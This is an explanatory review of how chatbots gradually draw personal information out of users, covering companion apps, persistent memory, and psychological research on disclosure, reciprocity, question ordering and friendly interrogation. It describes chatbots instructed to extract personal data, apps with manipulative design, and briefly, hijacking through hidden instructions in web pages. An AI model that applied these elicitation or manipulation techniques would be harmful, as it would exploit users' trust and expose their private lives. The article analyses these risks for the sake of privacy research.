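# How chatbots draw personal information out of people over long relationships

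## What is gradual elicitation of personal information?

Gradual elicitation means drawing personal information out of someone in small steps, over one long conversation or many separate ones, so that no single request stands out. Interviewers and con artists do this. A chatbot, a program that converses using a large language model, can do it with the same person every day for months, and with many people at once, while software stores every line.

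In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot in the first week of March how to sleep during the day, because she has just moved to the night shift. It gives her some tips and asks where she works. A week later, she wants help with a note to her son's school about picking him up late. The chatbot writes the note and asks how old he is. In the third week, her landlord raises the rent and she asks how to reply. The chatbot asks what she pays now and whether anyone shares the cost. She answers every time because each question is ordinary and follows from what she has just said. By the end of March, the stored conversations contain more about her than most people would give on a single form: her employer, the hours when she is out, the name of her seven-year-old son's school, the fact that she rents alone, and a budget that no longer balances.

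She volunteered the night shift because she wanted advice about it, so not everything in that record was elicited. *Self-disclosure* means telling another party something personal about oneself, whether or not anyone asked. Elicitation accounts only for the part that the other party draws out, with a question, a sympathetic remark or a guess that invites correction. Elicited and volunteered disclosures are hard to tell apart in a real transcript. She gave her employer's name in answer to a question, but she might have mentioned it two messages later anyway. A count of the personal facts in someone's chats therefore proves little about elicitation until researchers compare it with the count from a similar chatbot that does not ask for them.

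A form may ask for more than any chatbot does, but the person can see all the questions before answering and use that to decide when to stop. Elicitation also differs from theft. A thief takes information already on record, and elicitation is one way it gets there, so a chatbot that elicits more leaves more to steal. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the privacy risks of language models, describes conversation histories as a store of preferences, habits and secrets that attackers can try to steal from the system around the model.

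The definition includes unintentional elicitation. The verb "elicit" usually suggests a purpose, but some of the evidence concerns chatbots that nobody set up to collect personal information, and the information is recorded either way.

### The parts of a chatbot

A chatbot appears to the user as one thing, but it has several parts. The central part is the *model*, which takes in text and produces more text. The model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so anything it can use about a particular user must be in the text that the surrounding software supplies at that moment.

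Some of that text comes from the *operator*, the company or person who runs the chatbot. The operator writes a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. The operator may use it to give the chatbot a name, a manner and a list of subjects to avoid, or to instruct the model to find out the user's age. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* that platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe and Character.AI let third parties publish a chatbot with just a system prompt, and that the GPT Store alone held more than three million chatbots. So the user may know nothing about the person who wrote the instructions, even when the model and the website belong to a well-known company.

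A *session* is one continuous conversation, which ends when the user leaves or starts a new chat. The next session begins blank unless the operator adds something, such as *persistent memory*, meaning notes or past conversations that the chatbot keeps and consults in later sessions. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, built a simple version for a simulation. After each session, the model writes a summary, which the software adds to the earlier ones without rewriting them. When the next session opens, the model receives all the summaries, labeled as information about the user from previous conversations. Other designs keep a single profile and update it, or fetch only the notes relevant to the current request.

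A chatbot's memory is separate from the record its operator keeps. In half of their runs, Kaneko and colleagues gave the assistant no access to its old summaries, so it started each conversation without information about the simulated user. The summaries still accumulated, and the researchers could infer facts about the user from them. An operator may therefore hold months of a person's conversations even if its chatbot shows no sign of remembering that person. What operators may do with this record depends on their terms. Azam, Karim and Das (2026) note in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* that companies offering intimate chatbots often claim broad rights over it.

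### Three routes

The woman in the example could have met the same questions for three quite different reasons.

A chatbot may ask personal questions because someone built it to. In a randomised trial with 502 people, Zhan and colleagues found that chatbots instructed to collect personal information obtained significantly more of it than ordinary ones did. When a chatbot is built this way, the operator is the adversary, and their intention is written in the system prompt, where an investigator with access could read it.

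An outsider may also have taken control of an honest operator's chatbot, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the chatbot reads for the user. The user still trusts the familiar product, and the operator may not know about the attack. Du and colleagues count memory among the features that give attackers more ways to attack.

Gradual elicitation can also happen without anyone intending it. Kaneko and colleagues simulated an assistant whose instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged eliciting personal facts. In one conversation, a user mentions changing shifts, and the summary records it. In a later session, the assistant gives advice that assumes the user works shifts. The user agrees and adds a detail without the assistant having to ask a direct question, and the next summary records that detail too.

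The intended and unintended routes look the same to the user, who sees a friendly remark about her shifts in either case. They differ in who is responsible and where the evidence can be found, because the unintended route involves no instruction to collect information, only a pattern across sessions. Some products fall between the two. A *companion app* is a chatbot product sold as a friend, partner or confidant, and its operator may tell the character to take an interest in the user's life simply because people keep paying for a character that does. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined the five most popular companion apps and found that all of them had manipulative design features that serve to increase spending and engagement. Such an operator may end up with personal facts without having set out to gather them. Outsiders can seldom establish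 the motive, but they can measure how much personal information the app obtains.

### When is a personal question legitimate?

Many personal questions are harmless, and some are necessary. A chatbot that helps with a tax return, for example, needs to know the user's income. One rough test is whether a question is *off-task*, meaning that it asks for personal information the chatbot doesn't need for the user's request. Asking for the employer's name is off-task if the user wants advice on sleeping in daylight, but a chatbot helping with a rent increase has good reason to ask about the current rent. The test is useful because researchers can count off-task questions. However, it ignores what happens to the answers, and it doesn't help much with companion apps, where talking about oneself is the task.

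The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* fills that gap. It holds that whether a flow of information respects privacy depends on whether it follows the legitimate norms of its setting. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, contrasts this with the idea that privacy means secrecy. People share personal facts all day, mostly without violating anyone's privacy. Judging a flow requires specifying five things: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which it moves, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) concludes that changing any one of the five creates a different flow that needs a fresh justification. The same article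 observes that a chatbot user is usually both the sender and the subject, but that the people the user writes about also become subjects, as the seven-year-old in the example did without typing anything.

When a doctor asks a patient whether she has been feeling hopeless, old and fairly clear norms govern what the doctor may do with her answer. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, notes that patients expect confidentiality, accept that the doctor may consult a specialist, and would be shocked to learn that the doctor had sold the answer to a marketing company. These norms also help medicine work, since patients who fear where their answers will go may lie to the doctor or stay away.

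Companion apps also ask for personal information. Rauh and colleagues report that Replika, one of the apps they examined, gives new users a lengthy survey about their desires and mental health. The sender, the subject and the kind of information are the same as in a doctor's surgery, but the recipient is a company, and terms of service govern the answer instead of a professional duty. It is also unclear which norms apply, because nobody has settled what a companion app is for. Users may well apply the norms of friendship, under which asking about someone's mood is kind, but friends do not usually keep a searchable transcript. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) offers some evidence of this mismatch. Its participants had detailed norms for the assistant as a recipient of what they said, but much less detailed ones for the platform behind it.

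Nissenbaum has an answer to operators who might say that users agreed to the terms. She argues that consent works in medicine because long training, certification, peer oversight and professional codes support it. Patients rarely understand the details of what they sign, and they rely on that system. Online, users have only the agreement. Gradual elicitation makes their consent weaker still. The woman accepted the terms before the chatbot had asked her anything, and then agreed to give each answer separately. No one ever asked her to agree to the portrait of her household that the answers form together.

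That portrait is also difficult for contextual integrity. Nissenbaum compares inference to a food chain, in which higher-order facts feed on lower-order ones, and asks whether norms that suit the lower-order facts are enough for what someone derives from them. In one example, which she takes from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, a priest has let slip that his first penitent confessed to a murder. At a party, a man greets the priest and mentions that he was that first penitent. Listeners can identify him as the person who confessed only by combining the two remarks.

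A chatbot with memory can also bring up an answer long after the user gave it. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed users of AI companions about such episodes. One had deliberately opened a new conversation and did not want an earlier personal issue carried into it, but the software did not enforce the boundary the user saw between sessions. The researchers distinguish between permission to keep a fact, to use it in a particular situation, and to mention it openly. The round of interviews that dealt with memory included eight people, too few to show how common such expectations are, but the distinction holds regardless.

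*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether ordinary users reason as the theory supposes. The researchers gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody had shared their conversations. The scenarios varied in recipient, purpose, content and terms. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details changed people's judgements, but the recipient had no detectable effect. People judged sharing with a hospital no more favourably than sharing with a big technology company. This fits poorly with the theory, which treats the recipient as essential, although it also includes terms such as consent. Perhaps the respondents objected to anybody else reading chatbot conversations, which 82% of them rated as sensitive or highly sensitive. The scenarios also covered only what happened to conversations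 afterwards. The researchers didn't ask users how they would feel about the same question from a doctor and from a companion app, so that comparison rests on argument.

### How many people this concerns

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and found that about half use chatbots and one in ten use them for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives the detailed figures, including 20% for medical advice and 4% for companionship.

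*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a larger number. It found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had turned to a language model for social, emotional or personal purposes in the six months before May 2026. This loose definition includes people who used one to amuse themselves, which probably explains much of the gap. Within this group, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people, or roughly one in ten of all adults online. Only 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that their conversations were private.

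Most people in the Elon group used a general-purpose chatbot, either instead of a companion app or alongside one. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT, while 8% had used Character.AI, the only dedicated companion service among the products in the published results. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022.

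## Why do people confide in chatbots, and do they confide more over time?

Many people in the Elon survey had told an AI things they would not tell anyone else. Psychologists had explanations for this before language models existed. One is that people worry less about judgement when no person is listening. Another is that they talk to anything that holds a conversation much as they would talk to a person. An older theory about how people become friends predicts that people will reveal more as a relationship goes on. Researchers have tested that prediction on chatbots, with conflicting results.

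### Less fear of judgement

People hold back personal facts partly because the listener may think less of them or tell someone else. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested whether people fear this less when they talk to a machine. Participants had a health-screening interview with an animated character. Some believed a computer controlled the character, and others believed a person did. Those who thought it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing and made less effort to give a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

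The difference came from what people believed about who was listening. However, each participant had only one interview, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts. It also dealt with the fear of a human listener, which is separate from worry about what an organisation might later do with the answers.

Users of companion apps give similar reasons. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 of them. One said Replika was easier to talk to because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". Others said a chatbot doesn't know their friends and so can't gossip. Several were more willing to seek support from the chatbot than from people they knew.

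However, *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Merwin and colleagues that found people shared personal information equally with AI and with humans. Perhaps fear of judgement matters mostly for facts that people are ashamed of, which are likely to come up in a health interview. If so, it would have little effect on whether someone names an employer or mentions a night shift.

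### Treating a computer as a social partner

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues found that people apply social rules, such as politeness, to computers even though they know computers have no feelings. This idea is called *computers are social actors*. Hwang and colleagues explain that people don't have to believe the machine is human to respond this way. They fall back on the habits of ordinary conversation, which include answering questions and sharing something personal when the other party does. Hwang and colleagues also note recent evidence that desktop computers have become too mundane to have this effect. A chatbot gives people much more to respond to because it replies in natural and often affectionate language.

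This explanation is hard to square with the fear of judgement, because someone who treated a chatbot exactly like a person would also worry about its opinion of them. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) adds to this difficulty. In two randomised studies with 492 people, participants exchanged personal questions and answers by text with a partner whose replies came from either a human or a language model. In the more emotional conversations, people felt closer to the AI than to the human partners, but only when the AI was labelled as human. The researchers link the AI's advantage to its replies disclosing more.

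Believing that the listener was a machine made people less afraid in one experiment, but in another it removed the AI's advantage in closeness. These findings are compatible, because people can feel safe confiding in a listener they don't feel close to. Companion apps may offer both safety and closeness, because their users know that the character is software, but it has a name, a personality and a memory of earlier conversations. One of Chiu and Foote's participants was more careful with ChatGPT, which they described as a "very intelligent box", than with a companion that seemed to have an identity. Neither product could gossip, so the difference probably came from the companion's humanlike character rather than from fear of judgement.

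### Social penetration theory

Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out *social penetration theory* in 1973 to explain how people become close. They described self-disclosure as having *breadth*, the range of subjects people talk about, and *depth*, how private those subjects are. New acquaintances might talk about work and films. If that goes well, they move on to money or family, and later to things they have told hardly anyone. At each stage, people weigh the rewards of the relationship, such as sympathy and good advice, against risks such as embarrassment or gossip, and decide whether to go further or pull back.

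A chatbot changes both the rewards and the risks of confiding. It replies at once and at any hour, usually with sympathy, so the rewards are immediate, and the social risks are low. The main remaining risk is what the operator, or someone who steals the record of the conversation, might do with it. People can easily overlook this during a conversation because any harm would come much later.

The theory predicts that disclosure grows when a relationship is rewarding, so a fall in disclosure to a dull chatbot would be consistent with it. To test the theory properly, researchers need to know both how much people disclosed and whether they found the conversations rewarding.

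### Does disclosure grow over weeks and months?

For *Can We Be Friends with Mitsuku?* (2021), Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University had 118 people, mostly students, talk to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks and fill in a questionnaire after each conversation. Participants' ratings of self-disclosure, intimacy and the other social processes fell over time, and they felt little friendship towards the chatbot. Croes and Antheunis thought this was because the novelty wore off. After the first conversation, Mitsuku became predictable and people enjoyed it less. Mitsuku relied on hand-written rules, and its replies were much more limited than a current language model's. The participants were also talking to it for a study, whereas people who use companion apps choose to.

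In two 12-week studies, Marita Skjuve and colleagues followed people who were forming relationships with chatbots in their own lives. In the first, reported in 2022, the relationships of 25 Replika users did not deepen steadily. For the second, *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human–Chatbot Relationships* (2023), 28 people answered questions every two weeks. They talked with their chatbots about subjects ranging from emotional problems to everyday activities, but the range could narrow as the relationship matured. The depth of what they disclosed developed in at least four ways, depending on the benefits and drawbacks they perceived. Some found even conversations about their daily activities intimate. Such conversations matter for privacy, whether or not they feel intimate, because they can reveal where someone works or when they are out.

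This study was qualitative, so it describes how disclosure can change but not how much it changes on average. Hwang and colleagues measured the average over a month. They had 110 people who already used Replika or Character.AI talk once a week to a new, generic chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1 and could draw on the earlier conversations. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the depth of their disclosure at 3.8 in the first week, 3.7 in the second, 4.0 in the third and 4.2 in the fourth. They had rated the depth of their disclosure to their own companions at 4.7. Their ratings of how much they disclosed to the new chatbot hardly changed, from 4.4 in the first week to 4.5 in the last.

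The rise in depth is small, and dropout may explain part of it. Only 84 people completed the fourth week. If those who left had been disclosing less than those who stayed, the average would have risen even if no one had opened up more. The participants were also used to confiding in chatbots, and their feelings about their own companion chatbots strongly predicted how they rated the new one.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users for much longer. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Most of the others had left the recruitment platform. On three questions about how easily people opened up to chatbots, the average fell from about 5.1 to 4.9 out of 7. This is weak evidence of change in individuals, because the earlier figure covers everyone in the first survey and the later one covers only the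 331 people who came back and still used chatbots. Heavy users were also less likely to return. About half of the original group had used the app for more than a year before the study began, so any early growth in their disclosure would already have happened.

In the survey, people who used chatbots more intensively at the start reported more disclosure a year later, even after the researchers accounted for their initial disclosure. Disclosing more at the start did not predict heavier use later. This suggests that heavy use comes first and greater disclosure follows, although heavy users may differ from light users in other ways that the researchers didn't measure.

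These results fit the idea that people disclose more when they find the conversations rewarding and less when they get bored. They don't support a general rule that disclosure keeps rising. Disclosure may well rise early and then level off among people who stay, while those who get little out of the conversations stop using the chatbot.

However, gradual elicitation doesn't need such a rule. Suppose a user reveals six new facts in the first week, three in the second and one in the third. Disclosure has fallen every week, but the stored conversations now contain ten facts. The questionnaires in these studies measure how openly people feel they talk, and a person's answers can stay flat or fall while the record keeps growing. Counting the new facts in each session would show how fast the record grows.

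### Feeling remembered

Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, studied what might lead someone to open up from one day to the next. In the study, 24 university students with advanced English talked to InteLLA, a voice agent that ran on the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each student had ten daily sessions of about five minutes at their own computer. The agent retrieved relevant parts of earlier conversations as they talked, and it opened each later session by mentioning something the student had talked about before.

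After every session, the students rated ten statements from 1 to 7. Two measured how comfortable they felt disclosing things, one across a wide range of topics and the other on deeply personal matters. These roughly match breadth and depth in social penetration theory. Another two, on whether the agent remembered past conversations and whether it understood the student, were combined into a measure of perceived memory. The rest covered familiarity, the quality of the conversation and enjoyment.

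Comfort with disclosure rose by an average of 0.08 points per session, or about 0.7 points between the first session and the tenth. It was the only one of the five measures with a reliable upward trend. The rise was uneven, with 32 sharp increases and 18 sharp drops across 202 pairs of consecutive sessions.

They then tested whether one rating predicted a different rating in the next session. They compared each student only with themselves, and controlled for the student's current level of comfort and the general trend over the ten sessions. When students felt better remembered than usual, they were more comfortable disclosing personal information in the next session. The association was modest (coefficient 0.165) but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Good conversation was associated with enjoyment in the same session but did not predict comfort with disclosure in the next.

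The researchers tested 20 links of this kind, so about one would probably have looked significant by chance alone. The link from memory to disclosure remains significant after a strict correction for this, but a similar link from enjoyment to disclosure does not. Some evidence also suggested that disclosure made students feel better remembered in turn, which would create a loop, but this result disappeared when the researchers analysed the data slightly differently.

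Interviews with 18 of the students help explain the pattern. One described the agent's memory as "a springboard for conversations to expand". Another lost interest in building a relationship after InteLLA forgot the name of the student's cat and repeated its earlier questions, and from then on treated the sessions as speaking practice.

Each of the 24 students gave ratings on up to ten days, which is enough to show a pattern within this group but not how common it is among other people or with other chatbots. The study also can't establish that memory caused the change, because every student used the version with memory. The students' sense that InteLLA remembered them depended partly on how much they had enjoyed earlier sessions and how familiar it already felt. One of the two statements about memory was really about feeling understood, which could encourage people to confide whether or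 not the software recalled anything.

The ratings also measure comfort, not how much students disclosed. A student could feel quite ready to discuss personal worries and then talk about a film for five minutes. To learn how memory affects disclosure, researchers would have to compare what people tell chatbots with and without memory.

To make long-term conversations more rewarding, Sumida and colleagues recommend designing chatbots to remember a concern the user has shared and later ask how it has developed. A user may well appreciate the question, but an operator who wanted more personal information could follow the same advice.

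### The rules users set for themselves

People who confide in companion apps try to protect themselves. Several of Chiu and Foote's participants withheld their full names, photographs or government identity numbers. Some used a false name or a separate email address. One shared only "medium range" secrets, and another avoided saying anything about other people that would be upsetting to say to their faces.

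Most of these rules concern single items that identify someone directly. One participant thought any text was fine to share because nobody could trace it, but a face could identify someone. This is reasonable for a single message but less so for months of messages. The woman on the night shift could have followed every rule about names and photographs and still described her workplace, her hours and her son's school. Participants also talked to their companions about health, family and money, which their rules allowed.

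The rules could weaken as the relationship developed. One participant shared only basic things at first, then more as the chatbot seemed more human. Another said it was easy to "overshare, especially by mistake". Chiu and Foote link such lapses to the chatbot's friendly tone and apparent attention. Several participants felt that they had revealed more than they intended because of its memory.

Participants held different beliefs about what happened to their data. One assumed the company would keep a copy even after a user deleted a chat. Another trusted the company to use the information wisely, and a third thought their own data was probably not very important. One spoke as if the companion itself could decide which experiences to share with the company. Most felt in control of what they typed but not of what happened to it afterwards. With only 15 participants, some of whom came from a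 Replika forum, the interviews show the range of these beliefs but not how common each one is.

The Reddit posts that Azam and colleagues analysed show what people regret. One user discovered that a companion had saved memories about their social anxiety and the effects of a traumatic experience. They asked it to delete everything, were unhappy with its response and closed the account. Another cleared and archived a chat but kept getting messages from the character. A third could not reconcile a privacy symbol in the app with the company's written notice. The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "privacy" and "delete data", so they were likely to find people with complaints.

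Azam and colleagues also noticed that as users became more involved, their chats came to seem less like ordinary use of an app and more like a diary. Some users started to worry about who could read the chats only after this change. This is a problem for people who decide what to share at the beginning, because much of the record already exists by the time it seems sensitive, and a new rule about what to share can only limit what they add.

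### Does confiding in a chatbot help?

People confide in chatbots partly because they benefit from it. *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner, 2018) compared conversations about feelings with conversations about facts. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person, but a person wrote all the replies. Emotional disclosure had equivalent benefits in both groups. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the belief, but doesn't show whether a real chatbot would respond as well as a person.

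Later studies used real machines. Cross, Laban and their colleagues had people talk repeatedly to a social robot. Participants were in a better mood after the conversations, and over time they felt less lonely and found the robot's responses more comforting. But participants reported more loneliness and stress when the researchers framed the discussion around the Covid-19 pandemic.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Moods and loneliness can change over three weeks for many reasons, so the comparison with word games makes this a stronger test of lasting benefit than a study that only follows people who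 use a chatbot. But the trial tested chatting in general. It counted someone who spent the ten minutes on small talk the same as someone who discussed a bereavement, so it could have missed a benefit from confiding.

Zhang and colleagues found that people who kept disclosing more to chatbots over a year had slightly lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people, which seemed to account for most of the link. The researchers suggest that chatbots may displace human company. However, they measured disclosure, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already becoming isolated.

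The evidence is therefore better for short-term relief than for lasting improvement. In principle, a chatbot could offer that relief without storing anything, since the benefit Ho and colleagues measured came from a single conversation. But many people who use companion chatbots for longer want them to remember. Several of Chiu and Foote's participants worried more that the company would lose their conversations than that it would collect too much about them.

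## Does asking little by little work better than asking outright?

Asking little by little involves several things that tend to happen together as two parties get to know each other. The questions become more personal, the asker becomes familiar, each side confides in the other, and the requests keep coming. Many people assume that such small steps lower a person's guard, so that a woman who has told a chatbot where she works will find it easier to say what she earns, and later to admit that she is behind on the rent. Psychologists have studied these things separately, mostly with human interviewers, questionnaires and simple computers, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

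### The foot in the door

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) described the *foot-in-the-door effect*: people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. They called women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soap they used at home. Three days later they called again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the house, cupboards included, to list the products in it. Of the women who had answered the earlier questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who received only the second call. Freedman and Fraser also called another group first to describe the survey without asking any of its questions, and 28% of that group later agreed. Most of the effect therefore came from answering the questions rather than from having spoken to the caller before.

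The average effect across later experiments was modest. James Dillard and colleagues pooled the research in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) and found that, even under the best conditions, the correlation between receiving a small request first and agreeing to the large one was 0.17. In an experiment with two equal groups where half of all participants agreed, that would mean about 58% of those who got the small request first agreed, compared with 42% of the rest. The time between the two requests made no difference, so a week between sessions need not weaken the effect. But the effect appeared only for prosocial requests, roughly those that serve a good cause, and a chatbot's question about someone's rent is not one of them.

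Fleming, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, see more support for the effect in the literature. They cite evidence that it also occurs with antisocial requests and when requests are made through a computer. In one web experiment, 4.9% of visitors who were first asked to sign a petition donated money, compared with 1.6% of those who saw no petition. The donation request was again for a good cause.

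Burger (1999) argues in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* that several psychological processes may be at work at once. After agreeing once, people may come to see themselves as cooperative or want to behave consistently, but they may also feel pushed and resist. In an experiment that Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) report in *When Manipulation Backfires*, people who had agreed to a small request heard a larger one either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or a different one. The small request raised agreement except when the same person asked again immediately, which made people less likely to agree than if they had heard only the large request.

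A chatbot that follows one personal question with a bigger one in the same session is in that unfavourable position, because the same asker makes both requests without a pause. Waiting until another day avoids the problem. This is some evidence for spreading requests out, but it comes from a single experiment about favours.

### Repeating a request for personal data

Fleming and colleagues tested the idea on personal information. They recruited 27 people from a university panel, who answered 67 questions online on subjects ranging from their height and phone number to their politics and sexual fantasies. One to three days later, in a laboratory, the participants saw the items again in order from least to most intrusive and chose how far down the list to sell their answers. The researchers told them that any answers they sold would appear on a website for two weeks. Each answer sold improved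 the person's chance of winning £5. The researchers never published anything, but the participants said afterwards that they had believed their answers would be published.

Later in the same session, the participants decided again, for another two weeks of publication and another possible £5. The average number of items sold rose from 38.7 to 43.0. An online study with hypothetical requests found a similar increase, and people's concern about privacy did not change.

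This is direct evidence that asking twice can get more than asking once. But the second request was the same size as the first, so the experiment tested repetition, not requests that grew gradually. Every participant also decided twice, so they may have sold more the second time only because they had got used to an odd task.

In the questionnaires, participants scored an average of 85 out of 105 for concern about privacy, but the correlation between their scores and the number of items they sold the first time was 0.01. A correlation from 27 people is imprecise, but it gives no evidence that more worried people sold fewer items. Someone's stated attitude to privacy may therefore be a poor guide to what they will tell a chatbot.

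Fleming and colleagues also discuss *privacy fatigue*, in which people get so tired of trying to control their information that they give up. They thought two requests were too few to cause it. A chatbot that someone uses daily can make hundreds, so fatigue is a more plausible explanation in that case, although this experiment can't show whether it happens.

### Does it help to start with the mild questions?

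Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2011), in *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose*, found that people were most likely to make admissions when a questionnaire went from its most to its least intrusive questions, and less likely when the order was reversed. If small steps lowered people's guard, starting with harmless questions should have obtained more admissions.

Acquisti and colleagues explain this by saying that people have no fixed scale for how intrusive a question is, so they judge it against other questions they have seen. A question about income may seem mild just after one about sexual history, but it stands out after one about favourite films. In support, the researchers found that the order of the questions changed how intrusive people judged them to be. This effect also changed when the researchers reminded people about privacy at the start, or had them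 think about how intrusive a different set of questions was.

It is uncertain whether this carries over to weeks of conversation. Someone filling in a questionnaire has just read the earlier questions. A chatbot user may have last been asked something personal several days ago, and she is more likely to compare a new question with what she is trying to get done.

Research on requests for favours gives some reason to expect the contrast to fade. Dillard and colleagues also examined the *door-in-the-face* technique, which starts with a request so large that people refuse it, then follows with a smaller one. It worked about as well as the foot in the door, with a correlation of 0.15, but only when the smaller request followed quickly. The parallel is loose, because people in those experiments refused the large request, while many of Acquisti and colleagues' respondents answered the intrusive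 questions. But both effects depend on a request seeming small compared with a larger one.

The case for slow escalation largely depends on which earlier question people use for comparison. Acquisti and colleagues describe answers as anchored by the opening questions. If chatbot users still had the opening questions in mind after two months, later questions would eventually seem much more personal. But if they compared each question only with the one before it, every step would seem small and they might not notice the overall change. A questionnaire that takes a few minutes can't show which comparison they would make over two months.

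Some products start with sensitive questions. Replika's survey for new users, which Rauh and colleagues described, asks about desires and mental health. That is closer to the order that produced more admissions, and it might make later questions about work or family seem trivial. It might also drive some people away, because users can close an app at any time, whereas people in an experiment have usually agreed to finish the questionnaire. The operator learns nothing more from a user who leaves on the first day.

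### Giving a confidence to get one

People tend to answer one personal disclosure with another, which psychologists call *reciprocity*. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) had a computer ask people personal questions. Moon varied whether the computer first disclosed something about itself and whether the questions became intimate gradually. People gave more intimate answers when the computer disclosed first and the exchange built up slowly. They did so even though the computer had no private life to reveal and disclosed such things as its processing speed and its tendency to crash.

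Moon's result on order seems to contradict that of Acquisti and colleagues. One possible reason is that Moon's computer disclosed something before each question, so people may have seen the increasingly intimate questions as part of a mutual exchange. Acquisti and colleagues' questionnaire included no disclosures, so people who noticed the questions becoming more intrusive didn't have that reason to continue. The experiments also took place about a decade apart and asked for different things. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to vary the order of the questions and the computer's disclosures within the same kind of conversation, and count the same kind of answer.

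Text chat may strengthen the effect. In *From Perception to Behavior*, Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock proposed that people disclose more intimate things in text chat than face to face because a partner's first disclosure seems more intimate in text, where there is little else to go on, and people match the intimacy they perceive. The partners in the study were human, but chatbot users also learn almost everything they know about the other party from text.

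Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues (2020) tested reciprocity over a longer period, with 47 participants who each used a chatbot for three weeks. They had one task a day, which opened at five in the afternoon so that they would have something to report. The chatbot asked about their mood, the day's events and their stress, and it also asked sensitive questions. It handled these parts the same way for everyone, giving only neutral replies such as "I understand". Its small talk differed by group. It disclosed nothing to one group, made shallow remarks to another, and described deeper thoughts and feelings to the third. The last two groups had the same topics on the same days.

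People disclosed more deeply to the chatbot that made deep disclosures than to the one that made none, and the effect lasted the full three weeks. They also felt closer to the chatbot that made deep disclosures and enjoyed using it more. The chatbots asked everyone the same questions, so the questions can't explain the difference.

The study had only 47 people in three groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Lee and colleagues also told participants that the chatbot was based on a human counsellor's background and experience. Participants may therefore have taken its stories as a real person's, which would make them more like ordinary confidences than the stories a companion app invents.

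A more recent chatbot for students describes its own worries before asking about theirs. Park, Park and Seo report in *Self-Disclosing Chatbot* that students who used it named the causes of their stress more concretely than students who used an otherwise identical chatbot that disclosed nothing. The stress levels the researchers worked out from the conversations also matched a standard questionnaire more closely. Agreement to within one point was 0.94 with the disclosing chatbot and 0.86 with the other. This is an improvement for a counselling service, but it also means that a chatbot's invented worries can make the stored conversation a more accurate record of someone's mental state.

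People may reciprocate because they feel they owe something, or because the other party's disclosure shows them what is normal to say. Acquisti and colleagues found evidence that the second reason can be enough on its own. Their respondents were more willing to reveal sensitive facts after learning that earlier respondents had done so, although they owed those strangers nothing. This made people less uncomfortable about answering, without changing how they understood the questions. If a chatbot's disclosures work the same way, they don't have to be sincere, or even about the chatbot.

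### Friendly interviewing and what people think they gave away

Hanns Scharff questioned captured Allied airmen for the German air force during the Second World War. He was friendly, asked few direct questions and gave prisoners the impression that he already knew most of what they could tell him. Psychologists have turned his methods into the *Scharff technique* and tested it in role-play.

May and Granhag (2016) describe the usual procedure in *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information*. Volunteers, many of them students, play an informant who knows some details of a planned terrorist attack. The researchers instruct them to reveal neither too much nor too little. An interviewer then uses either the Scharff technique or the *direct approach*, a mix of open-ended and specific questions. The researchers then count the details that were new to the interviewer and compare that number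 with the volunteer's own estimate.

The most useful comparison for understanding chatbots comes from Simon Oleszkiewicz's thesis *Eliciting human intelligence* (2016), which tested the Scharff technique against direct questions in experiments with 60, 119 and 200 people. Volunteers interviewed with the Scharff technique underestimated how much new information they had given, while those asked directly overestimated it and found it easier to tell what the interviewer wanted to learn. The Scharff technique also generally obtained more new information, particularly from less cooperative volunteers.

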